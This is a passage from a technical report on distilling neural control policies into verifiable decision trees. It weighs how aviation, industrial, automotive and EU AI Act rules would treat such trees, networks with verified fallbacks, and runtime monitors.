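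Vos and Verwer instead searched for the tree with the highest return. They wrote the tests, the leaf actions and the frequency of each action in each state as one optimisation problem, and gave it to a standard solver. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1, their tree scored 0.68 on the icy grid and VIPER's scored 0.19. Both trees had a depth of 3, so they made at most three comparisons per decision. On 8 of 13 tasks, trees of this depth came close to the best unrestricted policy.

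This method needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition. Within two hours, the solver proved that it had found the best tree on only 7 of the 13 tasks. On tic-tac-toe, the largest task, its tree scored 0.43 and VIPER's scored 0.80. According to *dtControl2+ε*, the method does not scale beyond depth 3. With the *dtControl2+ε* tool, the engineer instead states how much return may be lost, and the tool looks for a small tree within that limit.

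*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents a program that needs only a simulator. It tries every tree up to a given size, with thresholds from a fixed list, and keeps the best. The number of trees grows very quickly with their size. With 20 thresholds for each of cart-pole's four variables, there are 80 possible tests. If each leaf picks one of two actions, a fixed shape with three tests and four leaves gives about 8 million trees. One with seven tests and eight leaves gives about 5,000 trillion.

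The program skips any threshold that could not have changed a decision in the previous simulation. For cart-pole trees of depth two, this reduced the number of simulated trees from 2.2 million to 49,000, and the search took about 0.2 seconds. Some searches at depth three found a tree that balanced the pole for 10,000 steps. The tree is guaranteed to be the best only for the simulated starting states, of which there were at most 100, so engineers would still need a safety proof for all the others.

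For larger problems, engineers can train a tree by reinforcement learning. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, introduced SYMPOL, the method behind many of the trees that König and colleagues later tried to verify. They compared its trees with distilled trees and with a network. The returns are averages over 25 test runs, and higher is better:

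| Controller | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Spacecraft landing | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |
| Tree trained directly | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |

The direct trees were also small, averaging 51 nodes, compared with 292 for the distilled trees of depth 8. On the pendulum, direct training avoided most of the performance loss caused by distillation. On a grid world with lava, the direct tree beat the network, scoring 0.953 to the network's 0.760. But the direct tree performed far worse than the network at landing the spacecraft, where Kohler and colleagues count a return of 200 as success. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees that test one variable at a time are better suited to tasks with distinct categories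 than to physical motion.

Newer methods have narrowed this gap. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* reports that its directly trained trees outscored networks by about 2% on a continuous-thrust version of the landing task and by about 3% on a simulated two-legged walker. *DiPRL* (2026) trains short programs directly, without a network to imitate or a separate fine-tuning stage.

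If a directly trained tree performs well enough, the manufacturer doesn't need to train a neural policy. Networks can still help during training. SYMPOL uses one to estimate future reward and then discards it, and Zhu and colleagues needed one as a guide for their torque-limited pendulum program. A directly trained tree still needs its own safety proof.

### Tasks that rule out a small surrogate

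Control from camera images is the clearest case, because a tree that tests one pixel at a time has no simple way to recognise an object that may appear anywhere in the picture. Even a small image of 96 by 96 pixels has 9,216 inputs. The Atari surrogates avoided this problem because they received numbers describing the objects on the screen instead of pixels (seven numbers for Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree).

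Dahlin and colleagues distilled into decision trees a network that uses images of this size to drive a simulated racing car. Trees of depth 16 or more matched the network on a single track, and a tree of depth 20 matched it on all three tracks. But the car always started from the same place, and the tests used the same tracks as the training data. The data for all three tracks contained only 4,068 images, so a tree could do well by memorising them, and the experiment doesn't show that it could drive on a new track.

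Even a tree that generalised well would be hard to verify, because a proof about whole runs needs a model that predicts the next input. For a camera, this means predicting every pixel as the car moves, including shadows and reflections. Bastani and colleagues defend their simplified inputs on similar grounds, noting that most verification tasks need a model in terms of quantities such as position and speed anyway.

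A manufacturer could use a neural network to extract those quantities and pass them to a verified tree, as in the taxiway example, relying on the network's accuracy. It could also leave the whole neural policy in control and give the fallback a different sensor, as in the laser-based braking system in Bansal and colleagues' cars.

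## What do aviation rules require of the deployed controller?

Aviation law sets broad goals, for example that failures capable of destroying the aircraft must be extremely improbable. The authorities then publish the methods they accept for showing that a product meets these goals, called means of compliance. A neural policy or surrogate that controls part of an aircraft is airborne software, for which the usual means of compliance is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C.

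A manufacturer may use a method other than DO-178C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the use of DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). An alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA has to approve it for each product. Equivalence is hard to demonstrate because DO-178C lists objectives but leaves much of the reasoning behind them implicit. NASA researchers later wrote out that reasoning in a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

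### From a requirement to machine code

Engineers begin with a safety assessment of how much harm a software failure could do. The assessment sets the software's level, which determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* explains that this keeps the expense proportionate to the consequences of failure.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
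|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of every condition |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Slightly heavier crew workload, inconvenience | 26 | No coverage target |
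| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No coverage target |

For a function that must hold an aircraft within 15 metres of a selected altitude, software engineers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They then develop these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. A compiler turns the source code into the executable program. Engineers record the links between these stages in both directions, so a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves.

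A derived requirement is a detail that designers add even though no higher-level requirement calls for it, such as the time constant of a filter. Engineers must justify it, and safety assessors must check that it creates no new hazard.

The tests also come from the requirements. Engineers run them against the executable program, usually on the aircraft's own computer or a close equivalent, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise (structural coverage). If the tests miss a piece of code, engineers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

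At level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the outcome. For the decision "if the height is below 100 metres and the landing gear is up", one pair of tests must show that changing only the height can change the result, and another pair must show the same for the landing gear.

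### Where a proof can replace a test

RTCA published several supplements with DO-178C. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that each one lists additional or alternative objectives for a particular technique. The supplement for formal methods is DO-333, which both EASA and the FAA recognise.

DO-333 requires the proof's notation to have an exact mathematical meaning and the engineers to justify every assumption. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. False alarms are acceptable, so a verifier that rounds its boxes outwards can qualify in principle.

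A proof can replace a human review, such as the one that checks whether the low-level requirements satisfy the high-level ones. It can also replace some tests of the code, if engineers show that the proved property still holds after compilation. Airbus has used proofs in place of unit tests for some of its flight software. Some tests must always be run on the target computer, because a proof about a program cannot detect a faulty memory chip or a wrongly configured processor.

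Structural coverage is meaningless for code that engineers verify by proof instead of by running it, so DO-333 replaces it with other checks. Engineers must show that the proof covers each requirement under all its conditions, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or parts that serve no purpose.

If engineers rely on the proof tool's verdict without checking it another way, they need evidence that the tool itself is reliable. Producing this evidence, called tool qualification, would be a large task for a research tool such as VESPA. For the pendulum, finding the coefficients of the polynomial E takes a complicated solver, but checking that given coefficients meet the three conditions is simpler. The manufacturer could therefore qualify only a checker, which would take less work.

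DO-178C and DO-333 cover software, whereas a closed-loop proof establishes a property of the machine being controlled, such as "the pendulum never leans more than 23°." Engineers can turn this property into a software requirement that, from every state in the safe set, the software's action keeps the predicted next state in the set. They can then prove that the surrogate meets this requirement. They still have to show that the prediction matches the real aircraft, which is part of the system-level work covered by another guideline, ARP4754B.

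### Testing a tree with 769 nodes

VIPER's best Pong tree had 769 nodes. Suppose a tree of that size holds the aircraft at its altitude. It has 384 tests and 385 leaves. The C code begins like this, with invented numbers:

```
if (climb_rate <= 0.37) {
    if (height_error <= -4.12)  command = PITCH_UP;
    else                        ...
} else {
    ...
}
```

Each execution ends at one leaf, so exercising every leaf takes 385 test cases. These also exercise both outcomes of all 384 decisions, because every branch leads to at least one leaf. Each decision contains only one condition, so MC/DC requires no additional cases. The 385 cases therefore meet the coverage targets for levels C, B and A.

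This assumes that each leaf is reachable by some input. If a tree tests whether the climb rate is at most 0.37 and, on the branch where it is, later tests whether it is at most 0.5, the second test always succeeds. The leaves on the second test's false branch are dead code, which engineers have to remove before they can reach full coverage.

Tests with full coverage can still miss a wrong threshold. If someone mistypes 0.37 as 0.38, a test case in the middle of each leaf's region will probably still pass. DO-178C also calls for tests at boundary values. Testing each threshold twice, once at its exact value and once just above it, takes 768 test cases, which together also reach every leaf.

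Full coverage is easier to reach on a neural network than on a tree, but it means much less. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. On a tree, 100% coverage at least means that engineers have seen every command the controller can give.

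### Tracing a learned threshold

The training program set the tree's first threshold to 0.37 because that value separated the network's recorded actions well, so the number cannot be traced to a requirement. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies this as a certification gap for learned models, whose parameters do not come from physics or requirements as those of a traditional yaw controller do. The paper is about machine learning in general, but the same gap exists for a tree.

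One response is to treat the tree as the software's design. A programmer can write the code from the tree without further information, so the tree fits the description of low-level requirements. The code then traces to the tree node by node, and the 385 test cases count as tests of those requirements, with the tree supplying the expected results.

The tree must still satisfy the higher-level requirements, and the safety proof helps to show that it does. Engineers can show that each leaf's command is safe throughout its region, which links all 385 leaves to a written safety requirement. But the same proof might also pass if a threshold of 0.37 were changed to 0.45. The choice of 0.37 is then a derived requirement, and the engineers need a reason for it, such as smaller altitude errors in simulation. DO-178C doesn't settle whether one such reason can cover all 384 thresholds, so the manufacturer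 would have to agree on this with the certification authority.

Engineers could also write more detailed requirements after training, which is how DO-178C allows them to reconstruct missing documents for older software. But these requirements might only describe what the tree already does. A requirement copied from Bastani and colleagues' faulty Pong tree would have listed its back-and-forth paddle movement as intended behaviour, and the tree would have passed every test. Requirements written after training are useful only if engineers derive them from the aircraft's hazards and the tree can fail them.

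The problem is smaller when the surrogate is smaller. The one-line pendulum program has only two coefficients. A control engineer can calculate how quickly the pendulum settles with those coefficients and how much model error they tolerate, and can justify them without mentioning the network. Justifying 384 thresholds one at a time in this way would be impractical.

Aviation does accept numbers that no engineer picked by hand, such as the entries in ACAS Xu's tables. But the designers calculated those entries from an explicit model of aircraft motion and an explicit list of penalties, so a reviewer can examine both and repeat the calculation. A distilled tree is fitted to samples of a network's behaviour, and nobody has written down why the network behaves as it does.

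### Does a learned tree count as machine learning?

Whether the tree counts as ordinary software or machine learning affects both the kind of evidence and the uses that an authority will consider. If it is ordinary software, DO-178C covers it up to level A, but the manufacturer has to solve the traceability problem. If it is machine learning, the new guidance replaces much of that traceability with evidence about data and training, but currently only goes up to level C.

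In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, which sets out what the agency expects from applicants until formal rules exist. The paper defines a machine-learning model as "a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs", with parameters "determined during the training process". A distilled tree fits this definition because its parameters, the thresholds and leaf commands, are determined by training.

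The definition makes no exception for small or readable models. Waller's later presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, describes machine learning as algorithms "whose performance improves as they are exposed to data". Its examples include regression analysis, which can be as simple as fitting a straight line. Taken literally, this description could include even the one-line pendulum program.

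A tree compiled into if-else statements looks and runs like a rule-based algorithm, which is an argument for leaving it out of EASA's AI guidance. But EASA wrote in Issue 02 that "already certified rule-based algorithms are not the target", and a new tree is not yet certified. EASA promised to define a boundary for each type of AI later. Issue 02 also defines "surrogate model", but as a simplified model that engineers use to estimate things like engine performance, so the definition doesn't help to classify a tree that flies the aircraft.

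EASA (2026) extended its guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI in Proposed Issue 03. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, EASA distinguishes symbolic AI, in which a reasoning engine derives conclusions from a knowledge base, from traditional programs, whose rules people write by hand and can trace. A distilled tree has no reasoning engine and nobody wrote its rules by hand, so machine learning remains the closest category.

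EUROCAE and its American partner, SAE International, are writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, defines a machine-learning constituent as one or more models with the data processing they need, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". This definition depends on what counts as a model, and the presentation does not distinguish learned trees from ordinary code.

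According to the presentation, the committee thinks a new standard is necessary partly because people cannot directly understand a complex model, which is less of a problem for a tree. Another reason is that a design developed by a machine is "not directly traceable to functional needs", which is true of the 384 thresholds.

The definitions suggest that the tree counts as machine learning, at least in Europe, but the boundary EASA has promised could still exempt some trees. A manufacturer should therefore plan for the tree to count as machine learning and ask the authority early.

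### Distillation and the gap in reinforcement learning

Neural policies usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. EASA's Issue 02 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and EASA left reinforcement learning to a later edition. The first edition of ED-324 will also cover only supervised learning, with models that stay fixed in service.

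Distillation is supervised learning in which the examples are states and the labels are the actions the network would take. A distilled tree could therefore fall within the first edition of ED-324 even though the network it imitates does not. An identical tree trained directly by reinforcement learning with SYMPOL would fall outside it.

An authority might not accept this distinction. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's objectives for training data include correct labels. In distillation, the network supplies the labels, and no one has shown that the network is right. The manufacturer could answer that a label is correct if it records what the network does, and that the safety argument depends on the proof about the tree. Both views are consistent with the definitions.

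EASA calls the new evidence learning assurance. It must show, among other things, that the model will "generalise with an adequate performance on unseen operational data". For a network, this evidence usually consists of tests on fresh data and statistical estimates. A verified tree can provide stronger evidence of safety, because its proof covers every state in the permitted set, including those missing from the training data. The manufacturer would still need test results to show that the tree holds altitude well.

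The requirements also depend on how much human oversight the aircraft has. EASA's Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or act while a person keeps full oversight and can override them. A drone that flies unsupervised falls under what EASA calls advanced automation, which it left for Issue 03.

### Which texts are in force

None of the new texts is yet a binding rule for machine learning in aircraft. EASA (2026) gave the dates of its own documents in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026.

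| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance on machine learning with human oversight | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Published for comment on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Published for comment on 10 November 2025 |
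| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing machine learning, up to level C | Still a draft in late October 2026; target date 31 December 2026 |
| Report on reinforcement learning for ED-324 | Analysis of what the standard lacks | Draft; target date 30 June 2027 |

EASA began formal rulemaking with NPA 2025-07, which it wrote in response to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation lasts three months and covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and knowledge-based AI to follow. EASA's plan for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on Issue 02, so the wide definition of a model matters for the future rules too.

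ED-324 has missed its June 2026 publication target. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists publication for the end of December. A second edition is to cover reinforcement learning, but the separate analysis that prepares for it isn't due until mid-2027.

The limit on criticality is the biggest obstacle for a neural flight controller. In Issue 02, EASA says it will initially accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B. The ED-324 committee adopted the same limit, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not yet agreed on guidance for the two higher levels. A controller whose failure could destroy the aircraft needs level A, so under either text a manufacturer cannot rely on a learned model alone to perform that function.

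### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has started with individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap encourages applicants to stay within existing rules and to use new methods only where the old ones are clearly insufficient. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant agree on an answer in an issue paper.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project at Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. The software recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function because an error would do little harm. The pilot makes the decision, so the software only has to meet level D.

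Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA agreed to a method of compliance based on this evidence and recorded it in an approved issue paper. Being only one part of a larger program did not lower the network's level. The case shows that the FAA can accept a network under its existing process, but this network was an adviser at level D, and a controller at level A would have to meet much stricter requirements.

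The FAA also has reservations about ED-324, which it thinks concentrates too much on how engineers develop a model and too little on the finished product. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the deployed model and show that the model meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended operating conditions;
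- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

A verified tree suits this approach because engineers can list its command for every possible input, including inputs outside the intended conditions, and the proof applies to the finished tree however they trained it. Its weak point is sensitivity, because the command jumps when an input crosses a threshold. The manufacturer would have to show that the aircraft tolerates these jumps.

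The manufacturer can also cite the principle of using existing methods where they work to argue for treating the tree as ordinary software under DO-178C. Test coverage can be measured on a tree, and a reviewer can read the code. But the FAA expects applicants to show that an AI system's decisions trace to requirements, so it would probably still ask how the tree's thresholds trace to them.

### ASTM F3269 and the unassured network

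A different standard, F3269, applies if the manufacturer keeps the network in control and adds a verified fallback. ASTM International, an industry standards body, first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, F3269-21, covers aircraft systems more generally.

F3269-21 treats the network as an unassured function, so the manufacturer doesn't have to trace its weights to requirements or show that its training was sound. But the components that protect the aircraft from the network, including the runtime monitor, the switch and the fallback, must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment assigns. If an unsafe command could destroy the aircraft, that is level A, which requires meeting all 71 objectives of DO-178C.

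This approach is attractive because the protective software is small and engineers can write its requirements in advance. For example, "Reject any action whose predicted result lies outside the safe set" is a clear requirement that engineers can trace code to.

If EASA also classes a fallback distilled from the network as machine learning, the fallback is capped at level C and cannot protect a function that needs level A. A hand-designed linear controller avoids this problem because it involves no machine learning.

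ASTM cannot make F3269 binding, so a manufacturer can use it to show compliance only if an aviation authority accepts it. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have generally accepted it for neural controllers on certified aircraft, so a manufacturer would have to negotiate its use project by project. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the emerging methods still being explored in Europe.

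The established rules for assigning levels are also stricter than F3269. Under ARP4754, if a catastrophic accident requires two independent functions to fail, engineers can give one of them level A and the other a lower level, but not below C. A network behind a level A monitor would then need level C evidence, and C is also the highest level that EASA will currently consider for machine learning.

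In Issue 02, EASA adds that engineers should not reduce the assurance level of items within a machine-learning constituent. This clearly prevents a manufacturer from splitting the network's software into parts and giving some of them a lower level. It is less clear whether using a monitor outside the constituent allows a lower level for the whole constituent. If it doesn't, the network itself would need level A, and EASA would not accept the network.

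### The evidence for each choice

For a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft, the three choices would need roughly this evidence:

| | Surrogate alone | Network with verified fallback | Network alone, citing the surrogate's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and tracing | For the tree, with reasons for its thresholds | For the monitor, switch and fallback | For the network, through its data and training |
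| Safety proof | Of the tree in closed loop | Of the fallback and its safe set | None that applies to the network |
| Match between model and aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes, for any simulation results |
| Tests on the aircraft's computer | Of the tree, with level A coverage | Of the protective software, with level A coverage | Of the network, where coverage means little |
| Evidence about training | If the authority treats the tree as machine learning | Level C under ARP4754; none under F3269-21 | In full, at level A |
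| Main obstacle at EASA | Level C ceiling if the tree is machine learning | Whether the monitor can lower the network's level | Level C ceiling |

A manufacturer that ships only the network could still use the tree to help a reviewer understand the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention extracting rules from a network as one way to meet EASA's demand for explainability, which is the ability to give people useful information about how a system reaches its results. The tree's fidelity to the network would indicate how far to trust the explanation.

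Even if an exact conversion, like that of Chang and colleagues, made the tree's proof apply to the network, the network would still be a learned model under EASA's definition, and the ceiling would still apply. The manufacturer could ship the converted tree instead, but its thresholds come from the network's weights, so they are no easier to trace than the weights.

The choice between a network and a tree matters less to the authority when the function is less critical. At level D, DO-178C sets no coverage target and doesn't require engineers to trace code to low-level requirements. Collins has already agreed a method of compliance for a network at that level. A manufacturer with a level D function may find it cheaper to document the network than to distil and verify a tree.

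## What do the rules for cars, industrial machinery and medical devices require?

Cars, industrial machines and medical devices each have their own safety rules, and replacing a neural network with a tree may change which of those rules apply. If the manufacturer keeps the network, an assessor has to decide whether a verified fallback makes up for the lack of a proof for the network itself.

### Industrial machines: control and protection

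IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It separates the control system, which runs a machine's ordinary operation, from safety functions, which keep the machine in a safe state or return it to one. In a metal press, the control system moves the ram, and a safety function stops the ram when a hand enters the danger zone.

Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. If the function has to act more than once a year, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level lowers that limit by a factor of ten.

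With this separation, the controller can be an unproved network. A control system needs no safety integrity level if it is separate from and independent of the safety functions. However, the manufacturer can't claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours for that system, and needs evidence for whatever rate it does claim.

The pendulum network of Zhu and colleagues would do far worse than that. It failed 60 times in 1,000 runs of 50 seconds, which is more than four failures per hour, so its fallback would act several times an hour. If the possible injuries called for level 2, the monitor, switch and fallback together would have to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, including failures of sensors and wiring. A proof about the fallback's software covers only part of that requirement.

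IEC 61508 accepts the architecture whatever technology the control system uses, as long as the protection is independent. The standard was not written with neural policies in mind. Among software design techniques, it lists AI only for correcting faults, and it advises against that use at safety integrity level 2 and above.

### Where a tree and a network fit in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, explains how AI relates to standards such as IEC 61508. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

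- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover it only partly, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

A second scale describes how the product uses the technology. Neither of the two worked examples in TR 5469 is a distilled controller, but its definitions suggest these placements:

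| Component | Usage level | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Verified tree that performs a safety function | A1: makes automated decisions in the safety system | I if engineers can analyse and justify it, otherwise II |
| Neural policy that performs a safety function | A1 | II or III |
| Neural policy used only to train the tree | B1: used only in development | II or III |
| Neural policy in control, with separate protection | C: affects the safety function indirectly; D if it has no effect on it | II or III |

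The tree's class depends on more than its format. Under TR 5469, engineers may treat a learned model as Class I if they analyse and verify its parameters after training and can support them with validated engineering knowledge. The one-line pendulum program could probably meet this condition, but a tree with 769 nodes would be harder to justify, as with tracing in aviation. TR 5469 warns that decision trees in real applications "quickly reach a complexity that defies understanding", and it doesn't settle whether a closed-loop proof can make up for that complexity.

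It also describes a more conservative option, in which a person studies a trained model and writes ordinary software based on what the model learned. This would suit a short program better than a large tree.

TR 5469 lists several protective designs for a manufacturer that keeps the network. One has a back-up controller built without AI, which may just switch off the power. Another limits what the AI can do by using an invariant set under a non-AI controller, much like the shields described earlier. A monitor may also use AI, but engineers then have to show that it is sufficiently independent of the system it monitors.

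This design still seems to fall under level C, since the report's example of that level is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the network needs its fallback several times an hour. The report offers no adequate methods for Class III technology at level C. The manufacturer would therefore have to gather enough evidence to put the network in Class II, or show that separation and control of its behaviour are strong enough for level D, where existing risk-reduction methods are sufficient for all three classes.

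TR 5469 is guidance, so following it doesn't establish compliance with IEC 61508. It also doesn't map AI to specific safety integrity levels, according to *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, an overview by the certification firm Nemko.

ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part successor, TS 22440. They registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which will contain requirements, as a project in May 2024. Part 2 will contain guidance, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* includes in its scope conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples, and comments on a committee draft closed in April 2026. The scope of Part 2 shows that the committee intends to address verified fallbacks, but it doesn't specify what evidence the committee will require.

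### Cars: dividing a safety requirement

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. If the risk is low enough, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in series-production vehicles. SGS's *Introducing ISO/PAS 8800* (2025) explains that engineers use it together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but performs inadequately, such as when a fault-free network chooses a bad action.

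ISO/PAS 8800 probably still applies to the controller when a tree replaces the network. ISO says the document mainly covers machine learning in general and doesn't treat particular methods in detail, and a distilled tree is a product of machine learning. The document offers little help to a manufacturer who wants to argue that the tree is ordinary code and the network only a tool for writing it, because its scope excludes specific guidance on software tools that use AI.

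A manufacturer that keeps the network can use a method in ISO 26262 called ASIL decomposition. It divides one safety requirement between two independent elements, so that each can be developed to a lower level than the original. An ASIL D requirement allows these divisions:

| One element | The other element |
|---|---|
| C(D) | A(D) |
| B(D) | B(D) |
| D(D) | QM(D) |

The letter in brackets records the original level. Each element has to satisfy the original safety requirement by itself, so two half-solutions don't qualify.

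Suppose a network sets the motor torque in an electric car, and an ASIL D requirement limits the torque to what the accelerator pedal's position permits. Under the last division in the table, the network needs only ordinary quality management, and a simple limiter must meet the full ASIL D requirement. The limiter calculates the highest permissible torque and cuts the motor's power if the network exceeds it. Under the division into B(D) and B(D), the manufacturer would need ASIL B evidence that the network never exceeds the limit even without the limiter, which is hard to show.

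Engine controllers have long used a similar arrangement, in which a monitoring layer compares actual torque with a permissible value. This is a precedent for using a simple function to supervise a complex one, but the complex function was conventional software.

Independence means that no single cause can make both elements fail and that a failure in one can't spread to the other, so engineers have to analyse any sensors, power supplies, processors, memory and software libraries the elements share. Even after decomposition, they have to integrate and test the combined system at ASIL D.

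It is harder to argue that a fallback is independent of the network if it was distilled from that network. The fallback learned from actions the network chose, and engineers may have used the same simulator to train the network and to prove the fallback safe. If the simulator assumes too much tyre grip, both controllers can fail on a wet road. The proof rules out unsafe behaviour that the fallback might have copied from the network, but only within the model used in the proof. A hand-designed fallback doesn't learn from the network, but it still needs a proof based on an accurate model.

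ISO 26262 therefore permits the architecture in general but does not specifically endorse it for neural policies. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on choosing AI technologies and architectural measures, but neither this clause nor the decomposition rules approve a particular fallback in advance. The fallback also needs a safe state to reach. Cutting motor torque usually provides one, but cutting power to an electronic steering system does not.

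### Does a distilled tree count as AI under EU law?

The European Union's AI Act applies across industries. Its definition of an AI system has seven elements, and a distilled tree clearly meets most of them. The tree runs on a computer, acts without a person approving each command, and produces decisions that affect a physical machine. It doesn't learn after deployment, but the definition doesn't require it to.

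A distilled tree with hundreds of learned thresholds appears to be an AI system even after a programmer has turned it into fixed code. The difficulty is that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and a list of if-else statements doesn't seem to infer anything. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) consider the system's whole life and interpret this phrase as referring to how developers build the system. They include supervised learning among the techniques that count, and distillation is a form of supervised learning.

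The exclusions don't clearly help. One covers rules defined entirely by people, and another covers basic data processing with no learning at any stage. The tree fits neither because it was trained.

The case for placing the one-line pendulum program outside the definition is stronger. The European Commission also excludes some established optimisation methods, such as linear regression, and systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could achieve. But its examples are tools that speed up calculations or make simple forecasts, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and none of them controls a machine. The Commission also counts some search and optimisation methods as AI techniques, which could cover the search that produced the program. A linear controller designed by an engineer without learned parameters is much more likely to fall outside the definition.

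The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The Commission rules out automatic classification and expects each system to be assessed case by case. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) criticises the guidelines as unclear. A manufacturer should therefore not assume that merely replacing a neural network with a decision tree will take a controller outside the AI Act's scope.

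### When is a controller a safety component?

The strictest product rules apply to high-risk AI systems, and few obligations apply to a system just because it is AI. An AI component is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws and those laws require third-party assessment of the product.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI system used only to optimise performance generally doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

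If a fall could injure someone, a tree that alone keeps a balancing machine upright would therefore be a safety component, even if it were called a performance controller. The same is true of a network without a fallback.

The amended definition doesn't settle how to classify a network with a verified fallback. The manufacturer could argue that the network's failures endanger nobody because the fallback catches them. An authority could answer that it must judge the network's failure without assuming that the fallback works. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, its memo on new Commission guidance, that realistic failure modes can make a component high-risk whatever its stated purpose. The firm advises providers to consider guardrails against those failures, but that advice doesn't establish that a guardrail removes the classification.

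The fallback clearly has a safety purpose. If it is a distilled tree, it is probably both an AI system and a safety component. A hand-designed fallback would also be a safety component but probably not an AI system, in which case the AI Act's high-risk rules would not apply to it.

The European Union also postponed the high-risk rules. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The second date is the relevant one for most machine controllers, but the rules reach different products in different ways:

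| Product | How the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Industrial machinery | The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | The Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts further vehicle-safety rules |
| Medical devices | The AI Act applies directly from 2 August 2028, together with medical-device law |

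The European Union recently moved machinery out of the group of products directly subject to most of the *EU AI Act* (2024), to avoid overlapping rules. For cars, the obligation comes from Article 109 of the Act, but it doesn't yet specify what evidence a manufacturer will need for a neural or distilled controller.

The European Union requires suitable training, validation and test data for high-risk systems that developers train. Where this requirement applies directly, the manufacturer of a distilled tree would have to defend the recorded states and the network's choices as training data, even though the finished product no longer contains the network. A hand-designed controller avoids this requirement because it isn't trained.

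### An insulin controller under US rules

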